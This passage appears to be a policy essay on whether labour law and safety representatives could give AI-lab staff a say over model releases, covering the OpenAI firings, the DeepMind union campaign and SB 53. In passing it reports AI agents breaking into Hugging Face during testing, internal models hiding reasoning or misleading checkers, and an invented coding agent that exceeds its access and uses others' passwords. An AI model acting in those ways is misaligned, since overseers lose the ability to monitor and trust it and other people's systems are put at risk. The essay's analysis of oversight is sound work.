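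These decisions show that managers sometimes accept costly delays. Researchers may well have argued for the pauses in private. But the managers who called a pause could also end it, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require them to ask the staff first.

### Internal reports and California's whistleblower law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all invite staff to report concerns internally. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns also covers breaches of its safety framework, and Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously. Google told the BBC that it had "dedicated channels" for concerns and strict rules against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

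It is hard to tell what these channels have achieved, because there is no public record when a manager quietly fixes a problem. Internal opposition clearly failed in one case at Google. In April 2026 about 600 employees signed a petition urging the company's leaders to avoid classified military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign a deal for such work. Google signed one, and he resigned.

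California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given some staff legal protection since 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might not.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful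 human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little for Google staff who object to military contracts.

Covered employees can take such a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. If they sue over a reprisal and show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule eases, for covered employees, the difficulty that miners have in proving a manager's motive.

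The largest developers must also let covered employees report these dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and normally inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. Of the existing channels, this comes closest to a duty to answer. But the company has to give the monthly updates only to that person, and it doesn't have to explain why it is releasing the model anyway. The OpenAI (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how the company's safety practices fit with the Act and with European rules.

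Raising a concern internally can also make it riskier to take it outside the company later. A November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten warns that a company can easily link a leak to an employee who complained about the same subject. It also says that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over whether to report it may read it repeatedly. The post recommends talking first to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice.

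### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), they argued that governments regulated AI so loosely that company insiders had to hold the developers to account. They asked companies to lift confidentiality agreements that kept insiders from doing so and to let staff raise concerns anonymously.

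Several current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". SB 53, a state law, later required the kind of anonymous channel the letter had asked for, at least for some staff. The letter may have helped to bring that about.

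A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,100 employees had signed at launch, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026).

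Many of the letter's signatories were executives. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. This support probably made the letter more persuasive in Washington and safer for junior staff to sign, but it also makes the letter a poor guide to what staff would say if they disagreed with their managers. The letter's main request was also to the government rather than to the signatories' employers.

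In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with nearly the same access as employees. The July letter and the Hugging Face break-in may both have contributed. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Employees who had signed the letter could complain about a delay, but signing gave them no right to see the contracts or set a deadline.

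### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. A resignation like this can get a warning into the news, and the financial sacrifice makes it easier to believe the person means it. But someone who leaves can no longer examine the company's next model or argue about it in meetings.

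Google DeepMind lost several researchers over military contracts. Andreas Kirsch left early in October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left later that month. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Google's agreements let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, where the company has limited visibility and no clear power to veto particular uses.

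Liguori also made public her employment contract, which barred researchers from ever sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, based on interviews with Liguori and two current employees, that the company was looking to amend this clause in existing contracts by December. If that happens, her resignation will have made it easier for others to speak out. Her resignation hasn't ended the military agreements, and the union campaign in London lost a supporter when she left.

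### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Astral Codex Ten post says that OpenAI accused them of leaking information and that the accusations "now seem to be false". The post gives no evidence that they are false, and the two sides' public statements don't settle the question.

OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly made its reasoning less visible to people. Investigators suspected three safety researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal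 Chats*.

The researchers deny breaking any rules. They also said they weren't the source of the article in The Information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

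Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him they were firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

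In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The company may have evidence it can't easily publish, or it may have punished people who worked near the leak, as the blog post suggests. An independent investigator with access to the messages could probably tell which.

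SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is right. Korbak's warnings to managers could count as protected reports if they described a specific and substantial danger, but a general worry about monitoring might not qualify. METR is a private organisation, so talking to it is not the same as reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority.

The firings may matter most to the people who still work at OpenAI. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid. OpenAI said critical debate about safety happened there every day. Both could be true, since people can argue freely in a meeting and still be afraid to contact an outside evaluator.

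### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, the news site Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some internal models were too dangerous to release. Some of the sources said internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

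Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that employees also feared executives would put profits first, and that some felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

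OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's point is fair, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. For the same reason, a representative consulted only before a public release could be involved too late.

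Two dozen sources show that more than one or two people are worried, but not how common the worry is, because reporters choose whom to call and worried employees have more reason to answer. After the report, some members of Congress called for more oversight, and one wanted to hear from the employees directly. But anonymous sources can't easily follow up with their own managers, who don't know whom to answer.

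### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The most organised campaign by staff at a leading AI developer began over war rather than the safety of new models. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The CWU and the union Unite then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff.

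The campaigners wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI. They also wanted it to set up an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds and restore a promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. DeepMind staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant.

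On 19 May DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through the conciliation service Acas, the CWU announced the next day in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union expected a formal ballot within months. In early November a third union, Prospect, reached an agreement with Google that lets it speak to the company's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement gives Prospect a chance to recruit members but doesn't grant it recognition.

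On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require an employer to recognise a union. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the same unions concerning Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain six months later.

By 1 December the staff were preparing to vote. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the organisers, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 employees. Two organisers told her they hoped more than half would take part. They also said managers had first argued that unions were undemocratic, and then that staff could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they worked on.

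The unions' formal request covered pay, hours and holidays but was understood to exclude business strategy, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Winning the vote would therefore not be enough to secure the demands that started the campaign.

Two of those demands resemble parts of mine safety law. The right to refuse a project is like a miner's right to refuse a task and has the same limits, although staff would refuse on moral grounds rather than because they were in danger. An ethics body could have more influence, but the union's announcement doesn't say who would choose its members, what they could read or whether Google would have to answer them. If managers appointed the members and could ignore their advice, the body would be weaker than an ordinary joint safety committee.

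### The case for staff unions

The Astral Codex Ten post argues that safety-minded staff elsewhere should organise too. It says a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already supporting interested employees and looking at different ways to organise. The post vouches for the organisers but gives no membership figures or results, so it is hard to judge how much support the group has.

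The post argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a dozen could make a company negotiate by threatening to walk out, without seeking official recognition. They might demand better protection against unfair dismissal, more staff for safety teams, a date for embedded evaluators to start work, or information about how much computing power goes to safety. An organised group could also make a company's promises more believable, because someone inside would be ready to object if managers broke them.

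The post's most ambitious idea is an agreement to strike between staff groups at competing companies. For example, OpenAI's managers might want to build a looped transformer, a model design that could make a system's reasoning harder to monitor, because they fear Anthropic will build one first. Staff groups at both companies could agree to strike if either went ahead. Neither company would need to fear being overtaken by the other, though a developer outside the agreement could still build the model. The post acknowledges that such an agreement might be close to the limit of what is legal.

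Mine safety representatives get much of their influence from law, while this plan relies on staff being hard to replace. The plan is quicker to start because it doesn't need new legislation. But a leading researcher has far more bargaining power than a contractor who tests models for harmful answers, and the contractor may see some dangers first. Researchers may also lose this power. The post warns that AI could begin to make them obsolete as soon as 2027.

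A threat to strike also works only if staff know about a plan early enough and enough of them object to it. Some will think the new design is safe, or that a competitor's model would be worse. An informal staff group would have to win over most staff, or at least a large minority, for each dispute, whereas Queensland's mine representatives can act on a single serious hazard without persuading a whole workforce to stop work.

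### When a researcher objects to a new design

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI hears that managers plan to train a model whose reasoning people will find harder to read. The researcher has no elected representative who could ask for the plans, whereas a smelter in Australia has to consult its safety representatives about a new furnace before ordering it. The summary of test results available under OpenAI's framework is of little use, because the company can't test the model before training it.

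The researcher can still object to a manager or write to the Safety Advisory Group. Many managers would probably reply, and a good argument might change their minds. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require them to give the researcher reasons, while an Ontario employer must answer a safety committee's written recommendations within 21 days. The researcher would get monthly updates on a report under SB 53 only if they could link the design to a specific catastrophic danger, which may be impossible before the model exists.

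The researcher could also look for support from colleagues. Some may share the concern without knowing that anyone else does, and none has the job of collecting these concerns and taking them to management. If the researcher turns instead to an outside evaluator or to researchers at another company, they will need to describe the design to make their case, and their employer may treat those details as secret.

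## Whether existing labour law reaches an AI release decision

Labour law mostly gives workers a say over dangers to themselves, and it is much less clear whether they also get a say over dangers to other people. A law that protects workers covers a mine's worst danger, because a methane explosion kills people who work there. But if criminals use a released AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the people they harm will probably have no connection with the company that trained it.

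Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Several of its staff have seen test results suggesting that attackers could use the model to break into hospital networks, and they think the safeguards are too weak. Managers have heard the objection and still want to go ahead. The staff's options depend on where they work.

### Safety representatives for British AI staff

The 1996 consultation regulations already oblige Google DeepMind to consult its London staff about their health and safety, though it can do so directly, without representatives. If the Communication Workers Union and Unite win the recognition they applied for in November 2026, they could probably appoint safety representatives.

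It is uncertain whether recognition would be enough if Google hadn't agreed to it. *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* apply when an employer recognises a union for negotiations on at least one of a list of subjects. The Central Arbitration Committee can impose recognition only for pay, hours and holidays, plus consultation on training, according to *Statutory Recognition*, its guidance for applications from 30 October 2026. But pay is one of the listed subjects, and the definition HSE cites in its notes covers recognition "to any extent". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also lists consultation on health and safety among the automatic consequences of recognition, if the union asks for it. So a union that could negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays could still appoint safety representatives.

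These representatives might not act for everyone who works on model safety. HSE says unions normally appoint representatives for the groups they bargain for. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, says the application concerns roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, so a researcher outside those roles might not have a representative.

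The larger problem is the representatives' narrow remit. Under the 1977 regulations, they investigate hazards "at the workplace" and speak for employees on their "health, safety or welfare at work". The employer must consult them about new technology, but only about its consequences for the employees they represent.

A representative at DeepMind could therefore raise concerns about exhaustion among people working late to finish a release, or distress among those who read violent material to test a model. Google wouldn't have to hand over a report about hospital networks unless the representative needed it to protect employees. The regulations tie the danger to the workplace, which weakens the argument that staff are at risk because they use hospitals too.

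Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to run their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it doesn't put outsiders' health or safety at risk. It is an open question whether a court would apply this to software that somebody else misuses. Even if it did, the company would owe the duty to the public, inspectors would enforce it, and safety representatives would gain no right to be consulted.

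Individual employees are in a slightly better position. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from reprisal for telling their employer that the health or safety of "any individual" is likely to be endangered, which would include a hospital patient. It also protects them for telling certain regulators, if further conditions are met.

The Act's protection for employees who act against a serious and imminent danger may help too. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that the "other people" an employee acts to protect could include the public. An engineer who refused to help release a dangerous model could cite that case, but would need to reasonably believe that the danger was imminent, and an attack might come months after the release or never. The company could also ask another engineer to do the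 work.

### Google's position on bargaining

Organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's managers say bargaining can't cover the company's contracts or technologies. If the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires the company to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. But the Act also lets the two sides agree to bargain over other matters, before or after the committee's decision. Lewis Silkin's list of subjects that a collective agreement can cover includes the "allocation of work or duties", which could include a right to refuse certain projects.

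The union might then struggle to enforce it. Most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", as Lewis Silkin puts it, so a union's last resort is to strike. An individual employee could go to court if the right had become part of their own contract.

A strike over a release would be legally risky. The law generally protects a union from being sued only in a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or who does which work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts.

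DeepMind's organisers are asking for a term quite close to that one. But Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982, and judges have since warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment one just by demanding a change to the contract.

### Acting together in the United States

American employees have some legal protection even without a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which normally means two or more employees acting together over their work. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore.

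Protection also depends on what the employees are acting about. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes a leading case, *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that even political advocacy can be protected if it relates to employees' interests as employees. The Court added that this connection could become too weak for the Act to protect the advocacy.

Health care cases better show what happens when the danger is to somebody else. In *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), a federal appeals court protected a nurse who had helped write a critical report for a body that accredits hospitals. The report was about patient care, but it also covered understaffing, which affected the nurses' own work. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses had called a state hotline because a nursing home was dangerously hot for its residents. The National Labor Relations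 Board, which enforces the Act, denied them protection because their complaint was about the residents' welfare and not their own working conditions.

On this reasoning, AI staff who complained that too few people were testing the model would be fairly safe, but those who said only that it endangered hospitals probably wouldn't be. The Astral Codex Ten post of November 2026 urges staff to organise but accepts this limit. It suggests demands that concern both safety and work, such as better protection for whistleblowers or limits on automating researchers' jobs.

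The post also suggests that even a disaster large enough to destroy the world would not legally count as bad for working conditions, because it would have to harm those conditions more than it harmed everything else. Staff could still strike over a release, but they would lose their legal protection against dismissal and have to rely on being hard to replace.

Some staff have no protection under the Act because it excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, among other things. A researcher who leads a team could be one. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning employees who help to set company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it held that a university's professors were managers because they largely ran its academic affairs. A safety researcher who only gives advice should still be protected, but one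 whose advice nearly always determined whether a model was released might not be.

Winning a union election wouldn't require the company to bargain over the release either. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court gave "product type and design" as an example of a decision that affects employment only indirectly. The company could refuse a union's request to discuss the model's safeguards.

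A clause in the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 looks more promising at first. Employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not legally on strike, so they don't break a no-strike agreement. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners had refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the air flow underground. The Supreme Court ruled that the clause protected miners only if they had objective evidence of the danger as well as an honest belief in it.

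AI staff might well have that evidence in their test results. But the clause covers only dangers "at the place of employment", and the hospital is somewhere else. The clause could help if a model was controlling laboratory equipment that might injure the people working beside it.

Even employees with a good case may wait years for a decision. In April 2024 Google dismissed staff after protests in its offices against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, saying they had disrupted the workplace. The dismissed workers complained to the labour board at the end of that month. When HR NEWS wrote about the case in autumn 2026, nobody had reported an outcome. For most of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed a member.

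### When a company's own safety council breaks the law

If an AI developer set up a safety council and let its staff elect the members, it could be breaking US law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, because companies had been creating unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, as any group in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

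The main modern case concerned Electromation, a small non-union maker of electrical parts in Indiana. In 1989 it set up five "action committees" of employees and managers to discuss subjects such as absences, smoking and pay. The company chose the subjects, set the size of each committee and paid employees for their time. The labour board ruled in 1992 that the committees were labour organisations and that Electromation had unlawfully dominated them.

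The ban covers safety committees too. In 1993 the board ruled against several at a DuPont chemical plant in New Jersey, where managers sat on them and could block any proposal. It said that "dealing with" an employer means a pattern in which employees make proposals and managers respond. A company can still collect individual suggestions and hold brainstorming sessions or meetings to share information. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it.

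A council that discussed only the danger to hospitals might be lawful, since that isn't a condition of work. But its members would soon want to talk about the size of the testing team, how long it has for each model and what happens to people who raise concerns. These subjects concern working conditions, so the law protects staff who organise themselves to raise them. The same connection would probably make the council unlawful if the company had written its rules and managers answered its proposals on these subjects. The board could then order the company to disband it.

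One way around this is to give the council real power. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the board allowed employee committees that ran much of a can factory in Texas, because they exercised management's authority rather than making proposals to management. A council that could delay a release might therefore be legally safer than one that could only give advice, although its members might count as managers and lose their own protection. Employees could also set up a group themselves, without the company's money or control.

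### The French public-health alarm

France has a right designed for dangers to the public. Under a law of 16 April 2013, workers must alert their employer at once if they believe in good faith that the products or manufacturing processes used at their establishment pose a grave risk to public health or the environment. A staff representative who learns of such a risk must also alert the employer at once.

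The worker or representative writes the alert in a special register, dates and signs it, and describes the possible consequences. The employer must tell them what it will do. If a representative raised the alert, the employer must also examine the problem with them. If the two sides disagree or the employer does nothing for a month, the worker or representative can take the matter to the prefect, who represents the state in each French department.

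If an employer ignores these duties and is later sued over a defective product, it can no longer argue that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

People seem to use the procedure rarely, but it is hard to say how often because each employer keeps its own register and the 2013 law doesn't require a national count. A worker who distrusts the employer may hesitate to sign its register.

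It is unclear whether the law covers software. The phrase "manufacturing processes" suggests legislators were thinking of factories, but "products" is broader. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product, though it doesn't govern French labour law. Representatives may have the easier argument, because the provision on their alerts refers to a grave risk without mentioning products.

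The kind of harm also matters. A model that could help attackers shut down hospitals or spread a disease plausibly threatens public health, but one that is merely good at bank fraud probably doesn't.

If the law does apply, staff at a French developer such as Mistral could make managers answer them about the release but couldn't make them delay it. In the example, the model would come out two weeks before the month was up. Staff could go to the prefect before then only if the two sides openly disagreed. A prefect can act against a polluting factory under environmental law but has no obvious power to hold back software.

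France's merged staff committees have more power over timing. An employer must consult the committee before introducing important new technology at work, and can't go ahead until the committee has given its opinion or the deadline has passed. The deadline is usually one month, or two if the committee appoints an expert. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before the consultation finished.

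A committee might use this right to delay a developer's plan to deploy its new model widely inside the company. The right is less likely to apply to a public release that doesn't change how staff work. Once the committee has given its opinion, the developer can ignore it.

### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council, a body separate from the unions that has legal rights to be informed, to be consulted and, on some subjects, to decide jointly with the employer. On those subjects, the employer can't act until the council agrees or a conciliation board with a neutral chair settles the matter. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

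The subjects include workplace rules on health protection and technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An AI system that records each employee's questions would normally fall into the second group. In January 2024, however, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it through their own accounts, so the company couldn't see what they did.

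Employers must also tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI at work and discuss with it the effects on employees. Since 2021 the law has presumed that the council needs an expert when it has to assess such a system. The employer pays for the expert, so the council doesn't depend entirely on the company's engineers.

These rights cover the staff's own working lives, and the works council has no veto over what the company sells. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints an economic committee, which is entitled to information about production plans and other business matters. The committee might learn of the release and could question managers about hospitals. But managers can withhold information if disclosing it would endanger trade secrets, and they don't need the committee's consent to go ahead with the release.

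Employees of large German companies can also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the top managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, these members hold half the seats. The board can require managers to get its approval for certain decisions, which could include releasing a model. Employee representatives could then consider public risks directly when they vote, but the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote to break a tie. To hold back a model, they would need to persuade at least one shareholder representative.

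| System | Right | Does it cover risks to the public? | Can it delay a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Consultation with staff or their safety representatives | No, only employees' own health and safety | No |
| Britain | Bargaining under imposed recognition | No, only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more | No |
| Britain | Individual protection for reporting a danger or acting against it | Yes, but acting against it requires a serious and imminent danger | No |
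| United States | Concerted activity | Only if the complaint is also about working conditions | Not by law, though a strike might |
| United States | Stopping work in abnormally dangerous conditions | No, only dangers at the place of employment | Only by withdrawing the labour of those who stop |
| France | Public-health and environmental alarm | Yes, if the risk is grave; uncertain for software | No |
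| France | Consultation with the staff committee | Not directly | Yes for use inside the company; doubtful for a public release |
| Germany | Works council's joint decisions on monitoring technology and health protection | No | Yes for use inside the company |
| Germany | Economic committee's right to information | Possibly, through questions about production plans | No |
| Germany | Employee seats on the supervisory board | Yes | Only if the board must approve releases and the employees' side wins the vote |

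## What would carry over to AI release decisions, and what would not

Labour law rarely gives AI staff a say over a release, so a safety representative who could influence one would need a new law or a company willing to bind itself. Elections and access to records would be fairly easy to copy from mining. The power to delay a release would be harder to set up, because a government inspector can quickly review a representative's decision to stop work in a mine, and AI developers have no close equivalent to that inspector.

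### Electing and protecting a representative

A developer could copy the secret ballot almost unchanged, but it would have to decide who votes. Queensland gives a vote to everyone who works at a mine, including contractors. If everyone at an AI developer could vote, the sales and legal staff might outnumber the people who see the test results. But if only safety researchers could vote, managers could dismiss the representative as one team's advocate. Australian law lets each work group elect its own representative. A developer could do the same, with one representative for the people who train models and another for the people who test them. Contractors who check models for harmful answers should vote too.

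Protecting representatives would need bigger changes. A mine representative's job includes talking to inspectors and the union's industry representative. Tomek Korbak, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different reason. Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, though OpenAI maintains there was a real breach of trust.

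A safety representative at an AI developer would need a written list of outsiders they could share confidential information with. They would also need quick reinstatement after a dismissal, as American mining law allows, because somebody locked out of the company's computers can't do much for their colleagues. Some reprisals would still be hard to prove. For example, a manager could give a researcher's experiments less computing power and say that another project needed it more.

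### Reading records instead of walking the mine

A mine representative can inspect a roof in person, but a representative at an AI developer would mostly read test results, training plans, and logs of what the company's AI agents have done. The representative would need an account with direct access to these, because managers who choose which documents to hand over can leave out the awkward ones. The company could see every file the representative opened, so it would need a rule against using those records to work out who had complained.

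Trade secrets needn't rule out safety representatives at AI companies, since California's refineries already have to show their trade secrets to employee representatives. An AI company has more to lose, because a competitor might learn a valuable design from a short conversation, but its researchers already know many of these secrets. Deciding what a representative can tell everyone else is harder.

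Consultation would have to start before training. By the time a model is ready for release, the company may have spent heavily on it, and its staff may have been using it for months. A developer also changes its models too often to consult on every change. It could borrow the California refineries' idea of a "major change", and consult when a new model can do something more dangerous than the last one, has access to more tools or is harder to monitor.

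### Stopping a run and delaying a release

Stop-work powers would transfer most easily to cases where an AI agent is already doing something dangerous. If an agent starts breaking into another company's servers during a test, somebody needs to stop it at once, and a mistaken stop would usually waste only some computing time. But switching off a model that customers depend on could cause harm, much as stopping a conveyor increased the load on a Queensland mine's roof supports.

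A release is different because the danger may take months to appear. A representative who could act only against immediate danger could rarely delay one. A lower threshold would bring back the Queensland companies' complaint about "unacceptable" risk. AI developers already have a similar dispute over the government's powers. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk in court before halting a model's training, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin objects that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year might not count as imminent.

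The case for a power to delay is strongest when a company plans to let anyone download a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies from other people's computers.

### Who would review the decision

An AI representative's decisions would need an outside check like the one that Queensland's inspectors provide.

Existing authorities aren't set up to rule quickly on a staff representative's objection to a release. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models and have their developers restrict or withdraw them, but it doesn't let a staff representative demand a ruling within days. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".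 A lawsuit may change how a company behaves later but is a poor way to settle a dispute about next week's release.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could write useful rules for representatives to cite, but staff would have little reason to trust it to judge a complaint against one of the companies that created it.

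### A model that exceeds its authority

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a coding agent in two weeks. Testers give it 1,000 tasks with clear limits on what it may access, and it exceeds those limits in 30 of them. In 26 of those, it only reads files outside its folder. In the other four, it finds somebody else's password and uses it to finish the task.

If customers gave the agent 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would exceed its limits about 3,000 times and use somebody else's password about 400 times. The password estimate is based on only four cases, so the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,000. Managers think a filter that hides passwords from the agent will solve the problem, but the tester who found it thinks the agent will get around the filter.

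Without a representative, the tester tells a manager. The manager may well agree to a delay, as OpenAI's leaders did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the manager doesn't agree, the tester can write to the company's safety group or report the problem anonymously. California's whistleblower law might entitle the tester to monthly updates, but the first update could arrive two weeks after the release. An engineer on another team may also have seen the same behaviour and assumed it was a one-off.

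A representative with consultation rights sees the results on the first day and asks other teams whether they have noticed anything similar. By the fourth day, the representative has heard from that engineer and asks managers to repeat the test with the filter on. Managers have to consider the request. They may agree because repeating the test takes little effort, but they can also refuse and release the agent on time. A duty to give written reasons would help only if the deadline were much shorter than Ontario's 21 days.

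A repeat test might not settle much either. If the agent used no passwords in another 1,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 times a day. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A representative who didn't know this could easily be too reassured by a clean result.

The third possibility is a provisional notice that an outside body must review. Australia's rules for these notices would fail here if a developer copied them unchanged. If the representative issued a notice on the fourth day, the company would have seven days to ask for a review and could wait until the eleventh. Its request would suspend the notice, so it could release the agent on the fourteenth, before the review was finished.

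For a release, the notice would need to stay in force during the review, and the reviewer would need a short deadline, perhaps five days. If the company disputed the notice on the fifth day, it would have an answer by the tenth. The reviewer could cancel the notice, require the larger test or allow the release if the agent couldn't log in to other systems. With that deadline, a mistaken notice wouldn't delay the release in this case, though one issued the day before release would delay it by most of a week.

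The notice would also have to identify a broken rule. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the representative could cite the company's own promises. But if the framework set no limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority, the representative would have nothing to cite. Companies might respond by making vaguer promises, which is a reason for someone else to set at least some of the limits.

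### The case for giving staff a formal role

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff are closest to the technology, know which fixes might work, and are extraordinarily hard to replace. One technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, although the number has since grown. The essay suggests that staff could use their bargaining power to win either an elected representative on the company's board or a body like a European works council.

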